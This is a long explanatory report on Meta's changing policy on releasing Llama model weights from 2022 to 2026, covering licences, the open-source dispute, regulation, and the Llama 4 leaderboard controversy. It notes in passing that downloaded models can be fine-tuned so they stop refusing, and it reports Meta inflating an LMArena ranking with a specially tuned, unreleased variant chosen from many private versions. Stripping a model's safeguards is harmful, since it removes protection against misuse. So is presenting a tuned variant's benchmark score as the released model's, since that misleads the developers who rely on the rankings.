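# Meta's changing position on releasing AI model weights, 2022–2026

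## How did Meta come to release its models' weights, and are they open source?

Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began letting outsiders download its large language models, programs that write text by predicting one word after another, in 2022. Its Llama family followed in 2023. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that users had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times by late 2024. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that open release was the best and safest path for AI. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In April 2026 Meta released a new flagship model, Muse Spark, but did not let the public download it. In October it made a version of Muse Spark available for download but withheld its strongest model. Meta had already changed its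 release terms several times, and its reasons at least once, before 2024.

### What a download allows

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. Developers measure a model's size by how many it has, so a "7B" model has about seven billion. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model without telling its developer, study its inner workings, or fine-tune it (train it further on new data to change its behaviour). In Goldman's example, a law firm could build a specialised legal model this way and own it. Others could use fine-tuning to stop the model from refusing requests.

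People can use a closed model only through a service that its developer or a partner runs. The Decoder noted that this arrangement let OpenAI control how people used GPT-3 and ChatGPT and filter out violent or sexual content. The developer can also fix a fault for everyone at once or cut off a customer. A company that regrets releasing an open-weight model (one whose weights the public can download) can close its own download page and send legal notices to other sites, but it can't fix or disable the copies people already have, and those people can still share them.

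### From OPT to the LLaMA leak

Meta's first large release of this kind was OPT-175B, in May 2022. Meta built it to match GPT-3, which outsiders could use only through a paid interface. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) argued that such limited access kept researchers from understanding why these models produce biased or toxic text. Meta put the smaller OPT models, up to 66 billion parameters, online for everyone. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories had to apply for the full 175-billion-parameter model, and the licence ruled out commercial use. Meta also published the team's logbook, an unusually frank record of how hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts during two months of training. The paper reported that OPT-175B was highly prone to producing toxic language and judged the technology "premature for commercial deployment".

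Six months later Meta released a model with fewer restrictions. Galactica was built for scientists and trained on data that included 48 million papers, and Meta offered both the model and a public demonstration page. *Galactica* (2022), the paper describing it, reported that the largest version, with 120 billion parameters, scored 20.4% on a test of hard mathematics problems, against 8.8% for Google's much larger PaLM. But scientists who tried the demonstration found that it produced fluent articles with invented references, on subjects including the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta took the page down on 17 November 2022, after three days.

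Critics called the model unethical and dangerous. A year later, in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president of AI research, said that people had mistaken a research project for a product and that Meta had "probably misjudged" their expectations. She said Meta withdrew the demo so that nobody would be misled into relying on it. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* noted that the model's code was still available to anyone.

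Meta went back to application forms with LLaMA on 24 February 2023. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) described four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, under a noncommercial licence, with access decided case by case "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, said Meta used the forms because people "threw vitriol at our face" the last time it had opened a model, Galactica, to everyone. That can only be part of the explanation, because the list of people who could apply for LLaMA is almost word for word the OPT-175B list, which predates Galactica by half a year. Galactica's open release looks more like an exception, and the uproar over it a reason to return to the earlier practice.

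Despite the access forms, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the full weights within about a week. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) had shown that the model's 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks while running on a single graphics processor, which made it tempting to copy. Meta filed takedown requests, including one to the code-hosting site GitHub that described a posted copy as copyright infringement. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, the company conceded that some people had tried to get round the approval process but defended its release strategy as a balance of "responsibility and openness". Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, later said the attempt to keep LLaMA private had been like Swiss cheese.

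### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and the senior Republican of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Zuckerberg. They acknowledged that open models help outsiders find flaws and keep a few firms from dominating AI. But they complained that Meta "should have known" LLaMA would spread, and appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment before releasing it. As an example, they said that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which a stranger poses as someone's son and begs for money, while LLaMA complied. They argued that a company can update a centralised model when people abuse it, whereas a released one "will always be available to bad actors".

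The senators asked nine questions in their letter, with answers due by 15 June. They wanted to know how Meta had vetted the researchers who received the weights, what it had done to track misuse since the leak, whether it had considered giving access through its own interface or restricted environment, and whether it had trained LLaMA on its users' posts. They also asked if Meta had any policy for deciding when a model was too capable to release. Zuckerberg declined to comment, but VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak* reported that he reaffirmed a "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI research" at a staff meeting the same week.

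Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat that the release was not an unacceptable risk. He said LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the best closed models, and a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had since released a better model with 40 billion parameters, so withholding LLaMA would have changed little. This is a reasonable defence of LLaMA, but it depends on the model lagging behind others and gets weaker as released models approach the highest capability of their time, which was Meta's aim.

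### Llama 2 and the commercial turn

Inside Meta, the leak had worked as an advertisement. Goldman describes weekly calls in which executives argued over the next model. LeCun and Pineau wanted a wide release because they expected outside developers to improve the model faster and more cheaply than Meta could alone. Others asked how Meta would charge for something it had given away, and what its legal position would be if someone used the model for a hacking spree. Zuckerberg decided in favour of release.

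Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, free for research and commercial use, with weights for both the base model and versions tuned for conversation. Meta (2023) named Microsoft its "preferred partner" in the announcement. Customers could fine-tune and run the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Microsoft (2023) promised a version optimised for Windows computers. Llama 2 was also available on Amazon's cloud and the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

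Meta had restricted LLaMA in February to prevent misuse, but in the July announcement it also wrote of open release that "we believe it's safer", because thousands of outsiders could test the models and report problems. Preparation accounts for some of the difference. Meta had hired outside testers to attack the conversational versions of Llama 2, and it published a guide to responsible use, which Galactica had lacked. But Meta did not explain in the announcement why its earlier worry about misuse no longer called for vetting users. The more obvious change was in demand, as Meta had received over 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA.

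Outsiders were less sure what the company stood to gain. In *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (Robison, 2023), Forrester analyst Andrew Cornwall argued that Meta wanted to become the default provider, and that a capable free model made it harder for Google or OpenAI to compete on price. Patrick Wendell of the data company Databricks later made a similar case to Goldman. He thought Zuckerberg had watched Apple and Google control the smartphone, and was giving the core technology away so that no one or two firms could control access to AI. None of these benefits brings in money from the model itself. Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, found the decision "hard to justify" on purely economic grounds.

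### What the licences permit

Llama 2 was free, but with conditions. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* requires a company to get separate permission, which Meta may refuse at its discretion, if the company's products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the model's release. Robison named as likely targets Snapchat, which had reported 750 million users, and TikTok, which forecasters expected to pass 800 million that year. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* of September 2024 kept the clause but counted users in the month before Llama 3.2's release.

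All users must also follow an acceptable-use policy, which prohibits crime, malware, weapons development and disinformation, along with some lawful activities such as military applications and the operation of critical infrastructure. If a user breaks these rules, Meta can terminate their licence, and the user must then delete the model. This remedy is contractual and depends on Meta learning of the violation.

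The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licenses also banned using the models or their outputs to improve any other large language model. This ruled out distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, unless the resulting model was itself a Llama. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a marked-up comparison, shows that Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. The new license instead required developers who distributed a model trained on Llama outputs to begin its name with "Llama". Meta kept this rule in its *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* of April 2025.

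Finally, Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the licence for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people domiciled in the European Union and companies based there. They may still use products that other firms build on the models. Meta's earlier *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2 has the same clause. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* attributed the restriction to the compliance demands of the EU's AI Act, which is plausible but an outsider's inference.

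Take a student in Lyon, a start-up in Texas with two million users, and a social network with 800 million.

The student may run Llama 2 on a laptop, alter it and share the altered version if she includes a copy of the licence. She may not download a multimodal Llama 4 model for a project of her own. According to Meta's FAQ for developers, if a firm in New York hires her to work from Lyon, she may use the model, but only for the firm's work.

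A start-up may build Llama 2 into a product and sell it without paying Meta, unless the product operates a power grid. It may not use Llama 2's output to train a rival language model. Llama 3.1's licence allows this, but if the start-up publishes the resulting model, it must include "Llama" in the name. If the start-up grows to a billion users, it keeps its rights to the versions it already has, because the licence's user limit applies only to the month before each version's release. Its users would be counted again for the next version.

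The social network may do none of this with Llama 2, 3.1 or 3.2, even as an experiment, until Meta says yes.

### The "open source" label

Meta called all of this open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term for software, disagreed within days of Llama 2's release. Its definition forbids licences from discriminating against persons or groups (point 5) or fields of endeavour (point 6). In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the organisation argued that the 700-million-user clause breaks point 5 and the acceptable-use policy breaks point 6. It objected to Meta calling the licence open source, not to Meta protecting itself from competitors. It defended the rule on fields of use by pointing to the Linux operating system, which came to be used in medical devices and rockets because its licence did not limit it to uses foreseen in advance.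 EleutherAI, a research group that releases its own models, took much the same view. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog* quotes it welcoming Meta's most permissive licence yet but regretting the "misinformation" about it.

The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* found that the Llama 3 series kept the earlier licence restrictions, and objected to a new one on people in the EU. It overstated the new restriction by saying that it barred anyone in the EU from using the model. The clause covers only multimodal models and exempts people who use finished products built on them. The objection still holds, because a licence that restricts people based on where they live discriminates against them.

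Definitions of open-source software do not cover training data, which matters a great deal for a model. The initiative therefore wrote a separate definition for AI, and completed version 1.0 in October 2024. It keeps the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose, and adds that developers must describe their training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Llama's licence alone is enough to disqualify it. Meta also disclosed less about its training data as its licences became more permissive. The first LLaMA paper listed its sources and their shares, from 67% for the web archive CommonCrawl down to 2% for the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Meta did not disclose the datasets behind Llama 2. For Llama 4 it gave a general description, which Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* reproduces: public and licensed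 data, plus material from Meta's own products, including public Instagram and Facebook posts. That description is not detailed enough for anyone to rebuild the model. The OSAI Index (2025), an academic register of how open AI models are, found no datasheet for Llama 4.

Clegg answered the critics in Goldman's article by comparing them to people who insist that vinyl is the only true way to hear music. He said that only a handful of scientific or low-performing models would meet the definition, and that "no one has copyright IP ownership over these two English words." He may be right about the words, but he did not dispute what the licences forbid. A more exact term was also available. The Open Source Initiative noted in October 2024 that Google and Microsoft had stopped calling such models open source and were using "open weights" instead.

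## Why did Zuckerberg argue for open weights in 2024, and what limits did he set?

Zuckerberg continued to call the Llama models open source, but he did not promise that Meta would always release them. He set out his conditions most fully in *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in April 2024, on the day the first Llama 3 models came out. Patel asked whether Meta would release a model that cost $10 billion to develop if tests showed it was safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg answered. When Patel asked whether it would help, Zuckerberg said Meta would have to evaluate that over time.

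Zuckerberg's optimism about open weights came from Meta's experience with hardware. Through its Open Compute Project, Meta had published the designs of its servers, network switches and data centres. Other companies adopted them, suppliers geared their production to them, and the lower prices saved Meta billions of dollars. Zuckerberg expected to spend tens of billions on AI, perhaps more than a hundred billion, so an outsider who found a way to run Llama 10% more cheaply could also save Meta billions. But he said Meta tends to release its infrastructure and not its products, such as the code for Instagram. He saw no sign yet that the model was becoming "more of the product itself", but if it did, release would be a "trickier economic calculation" because Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity.

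Zuckerberg's other limit was that Meta would keep a model back if it saw "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and felt that release would be irresponsible. "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do," he told Patel. Patel asked for an example of such a change. Zuckerberg did not give one, saying that it depended on which bad behaviours Meta would be unable to mitigate and that these were hard to list in advance. Patel said that other laboratories had written down which findings would stop a release, and wished that Meta would do the same. Zuckerberg called this a fair point about existential risks, but Meta was concentrating on fraud, violence and other everyday harms, which he guessed would remain the main ones for the next generation of models and maybe the one after.

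Zuckerberg gave no threshold for either limit that an outsider could check, but the limits were deliberate. A month earlier, in a formal comment to the US government, Meta (2024) wrote that "not necessarily every model should be open sourced" and that the decision should consider both risk and "business needs". It added that release might not make business sense "at first, or even at all", given forecasts that training a model would soon cost over $1 billion. Meta had already limited access to Audiobox, which generates speech and other sounds, because people could use it to impersonate others, and had not released a model that reconstructs images from brain activity.

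### The July letter

Zuckerberg mentioned neither limit in his open letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1.

Zuckerberg began by comparing AI to Linux. The big technology companies had once each built a closed version of the Unix operating system, but Linux, which anyone could modify, started out cheaper, became more advanced and more secure, and now runs most cloud servers and phones. He expected AI to develop the same way. The analogy is only partly apt, because programmers improve Linux by sending changes back to a shared body of code, whereas people who fine-tune Llama make separate copies, and Meta still pays to train the next model. Meta does benefit indirectly. In its comment to the government, it mentioned dozens of bug reports and requests from Llama 2's users, some of which led to changes in the next generation.

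Zuckerberg also argued that Meta should not depend on other companies' platforms. Pigman (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist*, quotes his complaint that Apple taxes developers, applies arbitrary rules and blocks new products. Zuckerberg did not want OpenAI or Google to have the same control over Meta's AI. But having its own model would free Meta from its rivals' rules even if it kept the weights private, so his case for releasing them also relied on the premise that Llama would stay competitive only if many outsiders built tools and chips around it.

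He then argued that Meta would give up little, because competition was so close that releasing any one model would not give rivals a large or lasting advantage, and because Meta, unlike OpenAI, did not depend on selling access to models. The first claim is hard to reconcile with his forecast, in the same letter, that Llama would lead the industry from the following year, since a company that is ahead has more to give away. The second was true, with the small exception that Meta wanted a share of the revenue when cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon resold Llama. He had told Patel that this was why the licence restricted the largest companies. Pigman reports a simpler explanation from doubters, that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field with a free model. This fits the letter well enough, since a latecomer has the least advantage to lose and the most to fear from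 being locked out.

Zuckerberg also predicted that, with Llama 3.1, most developers would begin to use mainly open models. Figures for 2025 don't support this prediction. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated at the end of that year that open models accounted for 11% of companies' language model use, down from 19% a year earlier. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, which sells closed models, so its estimate deserves some caution. But OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, also found that open models received only about a third of its traffic in late 2025, and much of that went to Chinese models. OpenRouter can't count models that companies run on their own machines, so the true share may be higher, but it would have to be much higher to be a majority.

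### Can large actors check small ones?

Zuckerberg's safety argument separated accidents from deliberate misuse. He relied on outside scrutiny to guard against accidents, as Meta had when it released Llama 2. He expected a balance of power to limit misuse by individuals and small groups, because if everyone has similar models, governments and large companies can use their far greater computing power to keep smaller bad actors in check.

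He had explained the idea to Patel with an example from computer security. Someone who already knew the security holes that people will discover over the next two years could break into almost any system, and a very intelligent AI might be in the same position. Open software lets banks, hospitals and governments get fixes quickly, so an attacker has less chance to stay ahead.

Patel objected that this may work against hacking but fail against disease. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune away a model's refusals, and a future model might be able to identify from a Petri dish why a smallpox sample had not grown and what to change. A defender with a better model might block a network intrusion as it happens, but people have to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine while the disease spreads.

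Zuckerberg agreed that people acting in bad faith would try to remove the safeguards. On bioweapons, he said he wasn't sure that everything worked like software security. He suggested that Meta could try to leave certain knowledge out of a model's training and keep watching the remaining risks, but Patel had already asked about someone fine-tuning that knowledge back in. Zuckerberg's weightier answer was that he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having much stronger AI than everyone else. That danger is real, but releasing weights isn't the only way to guard against it. Several competing companies selling access to closed models would also spread power, though less widely, and they could still cut off a customer who was making a bioweapon.

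In the letter, Zuckerberg added that models learn largely from information already on the internet, so the fair test is whether a model helps an attacker more than a search engine would. This was a good reply for the models of 2024, since Patel himself had compared their usefulness to a would-be bioterrorist with that of a Google search. It doesn't justify releasing a later model that does give an attacker more help. Zuckerberg had covered that case in April by saying he would withhold a model after a qualitative change in its capabilities, and his safety argument is weaker without that condition.

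### Llama 3.1 405B

The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, made these questions less hypothetical. Manning had defended the release of the first LLaMA by pointing out that a better open model already existed, but Zuckerberg told Patel that there was nothing like the 405B among open models. Meta trained it on more than 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Engadget's *Llama 3.1 is Meta's latest salvo in the battle for AI dominance* put their price at roughly $25,000 each, or $400 million in total.

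Training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This matches a common rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, or fragment of text, that the model reads. Meta trained the model's 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, and 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10²⁵.

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that its new models matched leading ones such as GPT-4 on many tasks. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, found the 405B model's benchmark scores competitive with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which OpenAI and Anthropic had released in the previous few months. The model handled only text, while its main rivals could also handle images. Meta had built versions for images, video and speech but considered them unfinished.

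### The AI Alliance and the NTIA

Meta had been taking its case to governments since before the letter. In December 2023 it founded the AI Alliance with IBM to promote open development. The alliance listed more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including NASA, the physics laboratory CERN, the chipmaker AMD and many universities. Maginative's *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, among others, were missing. Lazzaro (2023), in *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate*, described a field split into camps over openness, and the alliance's membership closely follows that split.

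In March 2024, Meta submitted a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy. As part of a review ordered by President Biden, the NTIA was asking whether the government should restrict powerful models with downloadable weights. Meta answered that the "most severe risk" was that the US would impose such restrictions. It argued that other countries would keep releasing such models, and developers would build on those from companies such as Tencent and Alibaba, or from the United Arab Emirates, which might not reflect American values. Meta also argued that keeping models closed would not guarantee safety, because thieves or insiders could take the weights.

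Meta also asked the agency to judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond that of existing technology and closed models. Criminals sent phishing emails long before language models existed, for instance, and the best defences are the same whether a person or a model writes the email. But Meta conceded that developers cannot patch a released model like ordinary software or reliably regain control of its weights.

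NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published a week after Zuckerberg's letter, adopted the marginal-risk approach. The agency found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to restrict access later. NTIA (2024) announced this under a headline about supporting open models, and Meta got the practical result it wanted, but the finding reflected a lack of evidence more than an endorsement of open weights. The agency also recognized that evidence justifying a restriction might appear only after a developer had released a dangerous model. By then, on Meta's own account, nobody could reliably take the model back.

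### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to follow a written safety plan and test for "critical harms", such as mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. In a June letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, objected to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Meta also argued, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), that developers would release less if they feared being liable for everything others did with their work. The AI Alliance supported a veto for similar reasons.

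Wiener correctly replied that the bill did not ban open sourcing. It also would not have covered any Llama model then available. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a newly trained model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Llama 3.1 405B used 38% of that computation. The $10 billion model that Patel asked about would almost certainly have been covered.

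For a model that large, some of the fears about SB 1047 were unfounded. The bill required developers to be able to shut down only the models and copies they controlled, and in its analysis, a California State Assembly committee told the open-source community to "rest easy" about kill switches. Supporters pointed out in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a company could still release a covered model after testing it for safety.

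The testing would have been harder to pass with open weights, though. A developer would have had to consider what others might do to the model later, including removing its safeguards. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have taken on a developer's duties only by spending more than $10 million and using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly as much computation as Meta had used to train the 405B. Otherwise, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not pose an unreasonable risk. A company that releases weights can't limit or monitor such changes the way one that sells access can. Developers would have had a legal duty to address Patel's objection about stripped safeguards. Sherman had a point that this would burden Meta more than OpenAI, at least from Meta's next generation of models onwards.

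Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, but his objections differed from Meta's. Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He did not mention open models, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. A law that addressed his criticism might have covered the smaller Llama models that SB 1047 did not.

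### The China argument

In his letter Zuckerberg argued that closing American models would not keep them from China. Chinese spies could steal the weights, which fit on a thumb drive, he wrote, so secrecy would mostly deprive America's allies, universities and small companies. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Databricks who opposed SB 1047, told The Markup that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the six best open models were already Chinese, according to a ranking method he had helped devise.

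On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had used an early Llama model to build a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised and broke its acceptable-use policy, and that one outdated American model mattered little beside China's own spending on AI. The licence had not deterred these researchers, but their work is poor evidence for Zuckerberg's claim about theft, since they did not need to steal the model. It is also poor evidence of serious harm, as early Llama models were well behind the best of 2024.

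Three days after the Reuters report, Meta made an exception to its ban on military uses and allowed US defence and national security agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, to use Llama. Meta had probably begun arranging these partnerships before the report, since three days was hardly enough time for them all, although the timing suggests a response. In March it had also told the NTIA that American open models served national security.

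R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, was a better test. It rivalled OpenAI's o1 on difficult mathematics and programming problems, and anyone could download it under a licence with far fewer conditions than Llama's. DeepSeek built R1 on its own model, so Meta could not have prevented it by withholding Llama. DeepSeek did use Llama as the base for two of the six smaller models it trained on R1's outputs. The other four were built on Qwen, the open models of another Chinese company, Alibaba.

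R1 showed that DeepSeek could build its own powerful model, which supports Zuckerberg's claim that closing American models would not have kept such AI from China, though he gave a different reason. But R1 also counts against the hope that American openness would keep American models ahead. The NTIA had recommended no immediate restrictions, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and Meta had released its largest model, yet less than four months after the veto a Chinese open model had overtaken Llama, which Stoica had expected to happen if the bill became law.

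## What did Meta say and do differently in 2025?

In February 2025 Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, which states which findings would stop a release, as Patel had wanted. Meta had committed to this the previous May, around an AI summit in Seoul. The framework applies to models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of their time. The accompanying announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), called open release "not optional" and essential to American leadership in technology, and did not present the framework as a retreat.

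### The Frontier AI Framework

Meta (2025) limited the framework to two categories, cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and listed three catastrophic outcomes for each. In the cyber cases, an AI carries out every step of a break-in to a well-defended company network, exploits unknown flaws in popular software before anyone can fix them, or runs long frauds large enough to do widespread economic damage. The weapons cases range from helping unskilled people make known, medium-impact weapons to helping experts develop new ones. An outcome qualified only if it was plausible, catastrophic, out of reach with existing tools, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. Meta did not include an AI escaping its developer's control.

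For each outcome Meta wrote one or more threat scenarios, which describe a step the attacker has to complete. If a model can't get the attacker past that step, Meta reasons, it can't bring about the catastrophe. The model's risk level depends on how much it helps:

- **Moderate:** the model gives no significant help, or "uplift", and Meta may release it.
- **High:** the uplift is significant but not enough to carry out the scenario. Meta may keep developing the model, but won't release it unless it can bring the risk down to moderate, and only a core research team has access.
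- **Critical:** the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario, meaning that it would not happen without this particular model, and Meta can't mitigate the risk. Meta stops development and lets only a few experts use the model.

Suppose Meta is training a model that it wants to offer for download, and the model turns out to be good at biology. Before training, staff will have estimated its abilities and picked similar models to compare it with. They test an early version for abilities, such as reproducing complete laboratory protocols, that are required for a threat scenario in which a small group with low or moderate skill reliably carries out complex biological work. If the model does badly, training continues, but if it does well, Meta may run an uplift study, comparing people who use the model with people who have only textbooks, the internet and existing AI models.

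Suppose people with the model do much better but still can't finish the work. The model is then rated high and stays inside Meta while staff look for mitigations. They could train it to refuse dangerous requests or filter its output, but the framework requires them to consider how they plan to release it and what tools an attacker might add. People with the weights could remove either safeguard, so the same model could be rated moderate if Meta offers it as a service but high if people can download it.

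If a later version does let the group finish, Meta pauses development and asks whether the attackers would still face another obstacle, such as obtaining a restricted pathogen. If so, Meta adds that obstacle to the framework as a new threat scenario and assesses the model again. The model can then drop from critical to high without having changed. If there is no other obstacle, Meta must not resume development until it finds adequate mitigations.

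Meta kept a lot of discretion. It set no numerical threshold for "significant" uplift and no fixed list of tests, because it considered the science of evaluation too immature. Senior managers made the final judgement, with outside experts involved "where appropriate". Because the uplift study counted existing AI as part of the baseline, a rival's release of an equally dangerous model would make Meta's look safer. A model was critical only if Meta couldn't mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context", so Meta could avoid having to stop development by planning a narrower deployment.

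Even so, Meta had now named specific dangers, which Zuckerberg had not done in 2024. The framework covers only safety reasons for withholding a model. Meta wrote that it intended to keep releasing models openly, but it did not promise to release every model that met its safety criteria, and it did not say when business reasons would justify keeping one closed.

### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

In July 2024, Zuckerberg predicted that Llama would lead the industry from the following year. Willison quotes him telling investors in January 2025 that the goal for Llama 3 had been to compete with closed models and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead".

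Meta released the first two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on Saturday 5 April. Both handle images as well as text. They use a "mixture of experts" design, which reduces the computation needed to run them by using only some of the model's parameters for each token. Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick has 400 billion, but each uses only 17 billion per token. *The Llama 4 herd* (Meta, 2025) also previewed Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters that Meta had used as a teacher for the smaller ones. Meta reported that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on several science and mathematics tests, but the model was still in training and outsiders could not try it.

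Meta advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, a website that shows visitors two anonymous answers and asks which is better. That put Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score came from an unreleased version tuned for conversation, which Meta called an "experimental chat version". When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it came 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons, and it fell to fifth when LMArena adjusted for style. The drop to 32nd exaggerates the difference in quality, since many models had nearly equal scores and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was popular with developers, also ranked low.

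LMArena tightened its rules and said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model. In The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), a Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and looked forward to seeing how developers would customise the open version. The reply did not address LMArena's complaint. Willison told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless to me", because he could not use the model that had earned it. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He said that users were seeing uneven quality because services were still setting up the models.

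Meta had also tested many other special versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports 27 private Meta models on LMArena in the run-up to Llama 4, compared with 10 from Google, the next most active company. It reports another 16 Meta models on LMArena's image leaderboard. LMArena let a few companies test many versions at once and publish only the score they liked best.

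A company that tests several versions of a model and chooses the best score inflates the model's rank, even if all the versions are equally good. Each score is partly luck because it rests on a limited number of votes, so the highest of several scores is, on average, higher than the score of a single version. Singh and colleagues tested this by secretly submitting two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model ended up 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

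Many of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that LMArena seldom showed its model to visitors. That is a reason to read their recommendations with care, but the experiment with identical copies does not depend on their motives. The authors could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they could not tell how much Meta gained by choosing among them.

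Other tests showed that Maverick was a decent, inexpensive model but trailed the leaders. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis initially gave it 49 points on its index, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but behind a DeepSeek model that scored 53 and used about twice as many active parameters. On a test of long-story comprehension, Maverick scored 28.1% at 120,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. Scout, which Meta advertised as able to handle 10 million tokens, scored 15.6%. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of the 101 that Epoch was tracking at the time of release.

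Behemoth was the only model that could still have fulfilled Zuckerberg's forecast in 2025, and Meta never released it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the Llama 4 family had fallen "significantly behind" its rivals.

### Zuckerberg's second interview with Patel

At the end of April, in *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, Patel told Zuckerberg that the gap between the best open and closed models seemed to have grown. Zuckerberg replied that it had been a very good year for open models. He said Llama had been the only really innovative one a year earlier, and now there were many. He still thought open models were on track to become the most used in 2025, but they did not.

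Zuckerberg was more candid about the leaderboard than Meta's spokesperson. He said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning. Focusing on such rankings had "led us astray", he said, so Meta now judged its models by how much people valued them in Meta AI, its own assistant. Patel objected that nobody could compare other companies' models on that measure. Zuckerberg thought Meta might be able to, by running other models itself.

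This answer also matters for openness, because the business limit Zuckerberg placed on it in 2024 depended on whether the model was becoming more of a product, and he was now judging Llama by how well it served a product. He did not make that connection, and described Meta's practice much as before, saying, "We build what we want, and then we open-source it".

Patel asked whether Llama's licence was too strict, now that DeepSeek was using the permissive MIT licence and OpenAI was promising an open model. Zuckerberg again defended the Llama licence's terms for the largest companies, but said Meta would have to reconsider if there were many other good models and the licence was putting people off Llama. He did not think that had happened, and said the complaints came mostly from "open-source purists".

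Zuckerberg was warier of Chinese models. He called DeepSeek a good team and its work impressive, but argued that American limits on chip exports had forced it to spend time on efficiency instead of images and voice. He thought Llama 4 was about as good on text with a smaller model, though he admitted that Meta had no reasoning model yet to compare with R1. He also worried that Chinese models contain values that light fine-tuning can't remove, and that code written by a model with ties to another government might contain deliberate security holes. In 2024 he had mainly feared that an untrustworthy government might have much stronger AI than everyone else. In 2025 he worried about what such a government could put into a model that other people used, which gave him a reason to want developers to choose an American one.

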